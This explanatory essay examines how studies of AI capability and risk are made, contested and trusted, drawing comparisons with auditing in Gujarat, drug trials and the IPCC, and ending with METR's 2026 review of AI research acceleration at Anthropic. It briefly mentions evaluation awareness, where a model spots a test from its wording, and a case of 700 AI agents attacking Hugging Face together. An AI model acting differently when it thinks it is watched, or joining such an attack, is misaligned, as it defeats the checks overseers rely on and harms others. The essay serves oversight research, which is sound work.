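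Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that some members of their core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, were already known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. The graders were also coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. To address some of these concerns, the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and got similar failures. It also published the reviews, the survey answers and the records of the agents' work, except for material about the still-unpublished paper.

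No person attempted the same questions in six days, so the study can't show how much of the failure came from the deadline. The agents' unused budgets suggest, though, that more time wouldn't have helped much. The grading would also have been more convincing if the grader hadn't known which papers came from an AI, especially with a few papers by people mixed in.

Blind reviewing has its own problems. NeurIPS once had two committees judge the same papers and found that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could also submit dozens of AI-written papers and announce only the one that was accepted.

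A pessimist's best reply is that companies may not need agents with good research judgment. Much of the work of improving AI is raising a known score, and agents are already good at that. Kirgis and colleagues admit they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended work. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do AI research.

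### Small models and the Mythos flaws

Soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and the software flaws it had found, AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding such flaws, reported that much smaller models could identify many of them. AISLE had taken examples from Anthropic's announcement, isolated the relevant code and asked the smaller models to examine it. Skeptics cited the test as evidence that Mythos was nothing special, and one essay called the test independent.

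Critics replied that the smaller models had not found anything, because AISLE had already chosen where they should look. AISLE also gave no false-positive rate, so a model that labeled all code dangerous would have passed. And AISLE had an interest in the result, since its business depends on customers believing that the software around a model matters more than the model.

Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions, or small units of code, are flawed. A small model flags nine of them, but also 5% of the harmless functions. If testers show it only the flawed functions, it looks 90% accurate. If it has to search the whole program, it raises about 509 alarms, of which nine are real. A model that found the same nine flaws and raised no false alarms would get the same score on the first test.

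The software's maintainers are better placed to judge, and their reports don't fully support either company. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, fixed 12 flaws in a January 2026 release, and AISLE had found all 12. That is good evidence for AISLE's complete system, which searches whole programs, but weak evidence about small models working alone. Daniel Stenberg's disappointing results with Mythos on curl count against Anthropic, but other tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find.

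A fair comparison would give Mythos and the smaller models the same complete programs and the same budget, and have maintainers count the real flaws and false alarms. AISLE's test did show that the smaller models could understand some of the flaws once somebody pointed them to the right place. This undermines the more excited accounts of the launch, but not Anthropic's claim about finding flaws across large amounts of code.

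### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested "reasoning" models that write out long chains of thought before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Apple used four puzzles that it could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. The models did well on easier versions and then failed completely beyond a certain difficulty. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

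Marcus welcomed the paper as a possible knockout blow to large language models. Alex Lawsen, then at Open Philanthropy, soon published a reply with Claude listed as its first author. It made two main objections:

- **Length.** A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. Writing them all out would exceed the amount of text that the models could produce in one answer.
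- **Impossible puzzles.** In a river-crossing puzzle, Apple had marked models as failing on versions with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. Those versions have no solution.

Marcus pointed out that the objection about length is weaker than it looks, because the models were already failing at around eight disks, where the solution takes only 255 moves and fits easily into one answer. Lawsen later said he had meant his reply as a joke and it contained errors, but the objection about impossible puzzles was correct.

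Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the tests and published the results in July as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs, as long as a solution existed, so Apple was wrong about that puzzle. Apple was largely right about the Tower of Hanoi, where the models still struggled at around eight disks even when the researchers allowed for the limit on output length. Outsiders could check Apple's claims within weeks because the puzzles were public, anyone could pay to use the models, and a computer can check each answer.

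### Whose view changed

I know of no prominent skeptic or pessimist who publicly gave up a position because a result from these studies contradicted it. The closest case among individuals is Marcus, who turned against the Mythos announcement partly because of what free models could do. This is a weak example, because he was moving toward his usual view of AI companies.

METR exists to warn about dangerous AI, but there is evidence that it can accept findings in either direction. A few months after its famous result that AI slowed programmers down, it told the public that this had probably stopped being true. It also published a post by a co-author of the biology trial, METR (2026), which accepted that the risk from AI in biology was lower than most experts had inferred from the written tests. The post reports that several unnamed people lowered their risk estimates after the trial.

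By contrast, 35 of the 65 forecasters who answered both surveys changed their estimates, though Parry and colleagues do not name them either. The difference may be due more to record-keeping than to open-mindedness. The forecasters gave an estimate, saw the evidence and then had to give another, which public critics seldom do.

### Fair objections and convenient ones

A useful test of an objection is whether the same person would have made it if the result had gone the other way. Marcus passed this test in 2024, when he attacked a reassuring study even though he usually thinks AI is overrated. The complaint about Apple's impossible puzzles also passes, since an unsolvable puzzle is a bad test whichever side the result favors. The researchers who ran the biology trial raised its low statistical power themselves.

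Other objections don't hold up. Some people dismissed the Apple paper because its lead author was an intern, but that doesn't affect whether the models solved the puzzles. Skeptics who complained that Anthropic had picked its best examples and left out false alarms should have made the same complaint about AISLE. Anyone who discounts AISLE's test because the company has something to sell should discount Anthropic's announcement for the same reason.

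The claim that the biology trial studied the wrong people is harder to classify. A pessimist who had always worried mainly about trained biologists can fairly say that a trial of novices doesn't address that worry. But OpenAI's biology threshold is about helping novices, and a pessimist who accepted it before the trial can't consistently call novices irrelevant afterwards.

Pessimists also object that the models in a study are out of date, nearly always when the results are reassuring. This selectivity is mostly legitimate, though it looks like bias, because new models are usually more capable than old ones. A finding that a model can't do something therefore loses value with time, but a skeptic can't dismiss an alarming result from 2025 by pointing out that today's models are better.

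### Slow studies of fast-moving models

The studies that people can trust most tended to take the longest.

| Study | How long the work took | What had changed by publication or soon after |
|---|---|---|
| Biology trial | Eight weeks of testing, and over a year's work for four people | Four newer frontier models |
| METR's first programmer trial | Part of early 2025 | Within about seven months, METR's follow-up pointed the other way |
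| AI research agents | Six days for each main run | Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 |
| AISLE's test | Soon after the Mythos announcement | Very little |
| Apple's puzzles | Published about four months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out | Anthropic had released Claude 4 |

Active Site's last session was on August 22, 2025, and the results came out 180 days later, on February 18, 2026. METR estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 89 days, which implies that it roughly quadrupled in that time. METR's measure covers mostly software work, so the gain in biology may have been quite different. Torres told Hindustan Times that the newer models seemed less likely to invent the kind of plausible but wrong genetic sequences that had caused his participants trouble.

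AISLE's test avoided this problem because it was quick, but it was quick partly because it skipped the hard work of searching whole programs and counting false alarms. Only the Apple replication was both fast and informative. It could be fast because each answer was easy to check, whereas a novice's laboratory skills take much longer to check.

A slow study remains partly useful after new models arrive. The biology trial established how often novices succeed with the internet alone, a rate experts had badly overestimated, and later trials can use that rate as a baseline for new models. The forecasters who knew the result expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later in 2026, which may test those predictions.

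The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, while LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions, cost an estimated $2.9 million to develop. Money was therefore a smaller obstacle than finding people who could run such a trial. The post proposes running a trial about every six months, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker written tests that developers run before every release. If a trial went badly, a developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released, but not on one that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back.

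## What auditing, drug trials and climate science show

People worried about self-interested testers long before AI. Investors suspect accountants of going easy on the companies that pay them, and doctors suspect drug makers of funding trials that make their products look good. In both fields researchers have measured how much payment and funding distort the results, which nobody has done for AI developers. Climate science has a dispute more like the one over AI, and one prominent skeptic settled his doubts by redoing the disputed measurements himself.

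### Accountants and their clients

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish accounts that investors can't check for themselves. The company pays an outside accounting firm to audit them. The firm wants to be hired again next year, so even without a bribe it has a reason to let doubtful figures pass. A company can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and auditors who expect this can profit from a reputation for leniency.

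Some evidence of the effect comes from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

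The best-known auditing failure is that of Enron, an American energy company that hid its debts and collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a nonprofit board that decides which firms may audit public companies, and investigates and fines those firms. The act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of each company's outside directors responsible for hiring the auditor.

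Under the act, audited companies still pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, testified in favor of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

Some proposals for AI borrow from the act. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board. A similar ban on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit would have a more immediate effect, because Accenture might have to choose between evaluating Anthropic's models and helping to sell them. Illinois's new audit law repeats the main weakness of the American system by leaving each developer to hire its own auditor.

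### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues then tested what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor. They worked in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that has required its most polluting factories to hire an outside auditor since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and reports to the pollution regulator.

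The scheme barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certificates. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Measuring the pollution properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently making up their readings. The three-year limit had not prevented this, so forcing American companies to change audit firms might not have achieved much by itself.

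The study covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a reformed system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
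- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system without telling the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles, the dust and soot from a boiler's chimney. In the rechecks, 59% of plants exceeded it.

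| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particle readings that fell just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors overstated the share of all readings within the law | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors under the new system still reported far too many plants in that range.

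In the second year, 15 of the 34 participating audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, they still found that it reported higher pollution for plants in the reformed system. So the reform did more than attract honest firms, and the terms an evaluator's staff work under should count for more than its assurance that they have integrity.

Plants responded by cutting emissions by 28%, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that ran the experiment. Plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the study. But doubling government inspections to about four a year did not significantly reduce pollution, according to preliminary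 results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same researchers.

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so they couldn't say how much each part contributed. They thought the parts depended on one another. For example, a plant could quietly pay an auditor extra on top of the fee from the pool unless somebody rechecked the readings. AI evaluators have adopted the parts separately. METR takes no money from developers, but it can inspect a developer's private systems only if the developer lets it in, and nobody repeats a random fifth of its tests. So the Gujarat experiment can't show how much refusing developers' money helps without the other parts.

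Rechecking would also be harder for AI. The auditors and the colleges used the same instruments and procedures, so a large gap between their readings usually meant that the auditor was wrong. Two honest AI evaluators can get very different scores from the same model if one is better at elicitation, as GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores showed. AEF-1 contains nothing as exact as a procedure for sampling smoke. An AI recheck would need a method that both sides accepted beforehand, or the first evaluator would blame the second one's technique.

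The plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, which is one reason the surprise visits were useful. AI evaluators face a similar problem, called evaluation awareness, when a model recognizes a test from the wording of the task. They can't surprise such a model in quite the same way, but they can read records of its ordinary work, which is the closest equivalent to an unannounced visit.

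The reform addresses pessimists' concerns better than skeptics'. Auditors in Gujarat had a financial reason to make plants look clean, just as a paid evaluator might have a reason to make a model look safe. David Sacks objects to METR's ties and its staff's sympathies, which a payment pool wouldn't change. Rechecks might help, since they can expose exaggeration as well as leniency.

Even a successful reform took years to spread. The regulator approved the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped pay for the study. Software now randomly assigns auditors across the state, and plants pay a fixed price.

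### What drug companies publish

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. It combined 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Manufacturer-sponsored trials were 27% more likely than others to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favorable conclusion. The conclusions of sponsored trials also matched their results less often.

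The standard checks of a trial's quality, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, did not explain the difference. A company can influence a trial before those checks matter, for example by comparing its new drug with a weak dose of an old one. Likewise, an AI evaluator could run a flawless test of a question that the developer chose because the answer would be favorable. Part of the gap may also have an innocent explanation, which is that companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

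A reader could use the 27% figure to discount a manufacturer's result without dismissing it. If half of independent trials favored a product, about 64% of the manufacturers' trials would. Despite that bias, a manufacturer's favorable result would still be some evidence for the product. No comparable figure exists for AI developers, and the drug figure can't be applied to them, because drug companies run their trials under rules that AI developers don't have.

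The bias seems a little weaker when industry pays only part of a trial's cost. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry alone paid for and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full trial plan made no clear difference. Heavily cited trials probably favor their sponsors more often than most trials do, so the difference between the two groups is more useful than the percentages.

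Most readers of medical journals never see the trials that companies don't publish. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does see them, because a company has to give it the results of all the mid-stage and late-stage trials it ran to win approval for a drug. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, a 2008 paper by Erick Turner and colleagues, used FDA records to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The counts below come from Psychiatric News.

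| The FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published paper would have seen 51 trials, and 48 of them (94%) would have looked successful. The FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) successful. The drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Reading the papers more carefully would not have corrected this, because 23 trials were unpublished. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the papers or the journals had rejected them.

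Reporting has since improved. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs by their count. Published results exaggerated the average effect about half as much as before.

Nobody could do the same study of AI, because no outside body appears to hold a complete list of the tests that developers run on their models. During METR's pilot with four developers, a company could have dropped out without anyone announcing it, just as a drug trial with negative results can go unpublished. Skeptics also have reason to want such a list. Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown a highlight reel of Mythos's successes, and a complete list would include any attempts it left out.

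### Registering the question first

A trial can also mislead if the researchers measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that improved. To guard against this, researchers register the trial in a public database before the results are in and name the main outcome by which they will judge it.

Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onward were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit.

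Their best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards, almost half the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the old rate.

Ordinary care for heart patients also improved around 2000, which made it harder for a new treatment to stand out, and the institute took a more direct part in designing its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their data can't establish that registration caused the drop. They did rule out a change in placebo use, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, and a loss of industry involvement, since industry had helped to fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials.

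Their table suggests a further reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials began receiving funding before 2000, the year the American registry opened, so registration can't have shaped how those researchers designed their trials. At most it stopped them from switching outcomes after years of collecting data.

Researchers were also slow to comply. Journals began requiring trial registration in 2005, but *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review that pooled studies covering 5,144 trials, estimates that only 25% of trials published that year had been registered. By 2015 the share was 52%. A voluntary registry for AI tests would probably fill even more slowly, because developers don't need a journal's approval to publish a safety report.

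Registration would help each side of the AI risk dispute with a different problem. In medicine the sponsor nearly always wants a positive result, but an AI developer might want an alarming finding about hacking, which could help sales, and a reassuring one about deception. If Anthropic had named its main measure for the Firefox test in advance, readers would have known whether to judge Mythos by its 72% success rate or by the 4.4% rate after Anthropic removed two flaws. If developers registered every planned test of deception, a pessimist could ask about any whose results were never published.

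A registry does not suit every discovery. For example, nobody planned to test whether 700 AI agents would attack Hugging Face together. Medical researchers label unexpected results as unplanned findings, which need a second trial to confirm them. Active Site's biology trial already worked this way, with a registered main measure and a separate, unplanned estimate of how much AI helped.

### How governments approve climate reports

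In climate science, the question of whom the public believes has caused more difficulty than sponsors have. In 1988 two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which now has 195 member governments. It does no research of its own. Every several years it recruits unpaid scientists to review the published research and report what it supports and how confident they are. In their reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.

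The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 works. Experts and governments sent about 78,000 comments on the drafts, and the authors had to respond to each one. The IPCC publishes the comments and the responses. Mistakes can still get through. A 2007 report claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and the IPCC admitted in 2010 that the claim had no sound basis. Climate change skeptics used the error to their advantage.

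Governments then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates and authors meet for a week or more and argue over each sentence until nobody objects. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. In 1995 Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates resisted a sentence about human influence on the climate, and the meeting eventually agreed to call that influence "discernible". By 2021 governments had agreed to call it "unequivocal".

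A government that has agreed to every sentence of an IPCC summary can't easily call it propaganda afterwards, but any government can also hold up a sentence it dislikes. In 2014 governments removed several figures from a summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the full report kept them. This resembles a developer's right to redact, except that anyone can compare the IPCC's summary with the full report and see what governments removed, while a reader of a redacted METR report usually can't see what was taken out.

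The IPCC's consensus binds few people outside the meeting. Kahan's experiments suggested that people with different values disagree even about whether the experts agree. Governments can also change their minds about the process. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

### The physicist who redid the temperature record

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the global temperature record for reasons that many skeptics of climate change shared. Cities had grown up around thermometers that once stood in fields, and cities are warmer. Many weather stations were badly placed. Climate scientists had used only some of the available stations, and had adjusted the raw readings in ways he did not trust. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded a project called Berkeley Earth to recalculate the record.

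The Charles Koch Charitable Foundation provided $150,000 of the funding for a study that would confirm global warming. The foundation's founder had made a fortune partly from oil and had paid for opposition to climate policy. If the funder's interests had influenced the result, they would have pushed it toward less warming.

The team used about 39,000 stations, more than five times as many as one of the main existing datasets. When a station's readings jumped, perhaps because someone had moved the thermometer, the team split the record in two instead of adjusting it. To test for the effect of cities, they compared rural stations with the whole set. They also compared well-placed stations with badly placed ones, using ratings from a volunteer survey organized by Anthony Watts, who ran a popular blog for skeptics.

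In October 2011 Berkeley Earth reported that land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, which closely matched the earlier estimates Muller had doubted. In July 2012 he described himself in the New York Times as a "converted skeptic" and wrote that humans had caused almost all of the warming.

Watts did not accept the results, although he had written in March 2011 that he would accept whatever the project found, even if it proved him wrong. He objected that the team had announced them before peer review and had studied a 60-year period instead of the 30 years he thought appropriate. Judith Curry, a climatologist on the team, objected to how Muller presented the most recent years of data. In 2012 she declined to be an author of the paper that linked the warming to human activity.

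Their objections were not absurd, and Curry's was about the cause of the warming rather than its size. But Watts had made his promise without saying which years the study should cover or when he would count it as finished, so he could object later without openly breaking his word. Under the adversarial collaboration procedure described earlier, he and Muller would have settled both points before anyone saw the result.

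The case is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It is a single case, and Muller had said before the project that human activity was probably warming the planet, so his views changed less than the phrase "converted skeptic" implies. Even so, he had specific complaints, chose methods that addressed them, and published a result he had not expected. It is not surprising that the work persuaded Muller more than Watts, since Muller did it himself and Watts was asked to believe someone else's results.

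Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan could play Muller's part in the AI dispute. They have run large tests of AI agents, and their group was surprised when agents did the engineering in its research experiment. But Muller had two advantages over them. He could get existing temperature readings, while the most disputed AI models stay inside the companies. He was also measuring something that had already happened. Rerunning a hacking test can show a skeptic that a model can hack, but it can't settle what models will do in 2030.

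### The nearest equivalents for AI

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, chairs it, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides its staff. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each. Some 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nominated an advisory panel.

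Like the IPCC, it summarizes published research and recommends no policies, but governments do not have to approve its text, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. The writers decide the final wording, which saves time and prevents a government from softening a sentence. But a government that never agreed to the text can ignore it without consequence.

The senior advisers to the first edition included Narayanan as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two well-known pessimists. Advisers don't necessarily agree with the report, but people from both camps commented on the same draft, and it described experts' disagreements openly. Skeptics have some reason to doubt its neutrality, since Bengio has warned publicly about the danger of advanced AI and his report depends on AISI.

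The American government has mostly ignored it. Weeks after the first edition appeared, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. The panel must summarize the evidence each year. In February 2026 the assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials said that the UN was exceeding its authority. Most governments have therefore accepted the panel in principle, but the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has not.

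Bengio is also a member of the UN panel, so agreement between the two bodies will count for somewhat less.

Both bodies rely on what others have published and don't test models themselves. If developers publish their reassuring tests and withhold some of the rest, even a careful summary of the literature will repeat the bias, as a summary of the antidepressant papers would have in 2008. No prominent skeptic or pessimist appears to have given up a stated position because of either body's work.

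### Speed, secrecy and too few testers

Slow methods work in climate science because the subject changes slowly. Eight years passed between the IPCC's last two reports on the physical science, and most of the older one's findings still held. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 89 days. At that rate, it grows about seventeenfold in a year, the usual gap between editions of Bengio's report. His team has published shorter updates between editions for this reason.

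Yearly audits suit financial accounts because the accounts describe a year that is over. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. Kalkar and colleagues would apply each finding only to the exact version and use that the evaluator examined. These rules are sensible, but they would leave a developer that updates its models every month without a valid audit for much of the year.

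One way around this is to keep evaluators on site at AI developers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production. They recommend continuous assessment of how developers use AI internally, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. By METR's estimate, even a quarterly report would describe models about one doubling behind.

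Working on site would also help protect secrets, because evaluators could read sensitive material without taking copies away. Financial auditors routinely see secrets and publish only a short opinion, which investors accept because public accounting standards define what the auditor is vouching for. No such standard exists for a statement that a model's risk is low. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They don't think the top two are technically possible yet.

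The FDA handles secrecy in another way. It receives companies' trial results, including unfavorable ones, and later publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves. Turner could find the missing antidepressant trials only because those reviews existed. AISI and its American counterpart currently see what developers choose to show them. If a law gave a government institute every test result, it could publish similar reviews of AI models, and it could delay publication until a model was obsolete.

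The shortage of testers is harder to fix. Gujarat's 473 plants used 42 audit firms in the first year, and more firms volunteered for the reformed system than it had room for. Random assignment made sense because the firms were roughly interchangeable. AI has only a few dozen evaluation organizations worldwide, with very different skills, and only a few have tested an unreleased model from inside a developer. An administrator choosing at random among three candidates would often pick one unsuited to the job.

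Rechecks would also have to be much more frequent for AI evaluations. A team of auditors in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each audit had a one in five chance of being rechecked, a team doing 15 would have less than a 4% chance of avoiding every recheck. At the same recheck rate, an AI evaluator that did two reviews a year would have a 64% chance. To deter it as effectively, somebody would have to recheck more than 80% of its reviews, and the few other people qualified to do this would spend much of their time on it.

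## A test case: METR's 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Pessimists care about the answer because AI that greatly speeds up its own development could acquire dangerous abilities suddenly. The answer also matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning threshold. METR published its conclusions on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

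Both sides had reasons to doubt the result before reading it. Skeptics could object that METR's staff already feared losing control of AI, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Pessimists could object that Anthropic decided what METR saw and how much of the evidence METR could publish.

### What METR could examine

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, as usual, but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, staff use of AI, and forecasts for a future model. The project was separate from the employee-like access METR received in October, and began before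 it.

One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. The assessment therefore depends on numbers that Anthropic produced. Anthropic would have struggled to invent them, since false figures would have had to agree across many records and interviews, but it could more easily have left things out. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the agreed scope of the interviews excluded some topics. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on that question, but many pessimists would have wanted the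 answer.

METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed people on the subject. The two collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help probably saved weeks, but it also meant that METR saw much of the evidence as Anthropic's specialists had arranged it.

### How much faster

METR's main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

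The interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. It covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not METR's choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about the range of difficulty in the benchmarks, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
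| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's figure in its Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

All of these figures are above 1, so the evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly strong, but the evidence that its pace has doubled is weaker. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR offered two possible reasons why the figure across all developers is lower: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

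Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the answer. METR was unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as an explanation for the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI would be multiplying that pace by about 1.7. In August Anthropic had compared its pace with what it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). By that comparison, a reader could accept METR's estimates and still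 think that AI had not quite doubled the pace.

The interviews help explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, which staff answered by clicking emoji, they said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these answers very little weight. Its own trial had shown that programmers judge their speed badly, and an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

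METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that was likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

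### The threshold and the private risk report

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

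METR published a companion review of the report's section on automated research. It had found the February version of that section poorly supported. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. It also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

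This is the most useful thing METR found, because nobody outside the company could otherwise have compared the two versions. It supports the pessimists' suspicion that developers describe results near a threshold in the most reassuring terms. It also counts against the simplest marketing theory, since a company that wanted to alarm people would have published the plausible figure above 2. Anthropic's public sentence was arguably true, and the company gave METR the document it needed for the comparison, so the finding is evidence of selective wording and not of an attempt to deceive METR.

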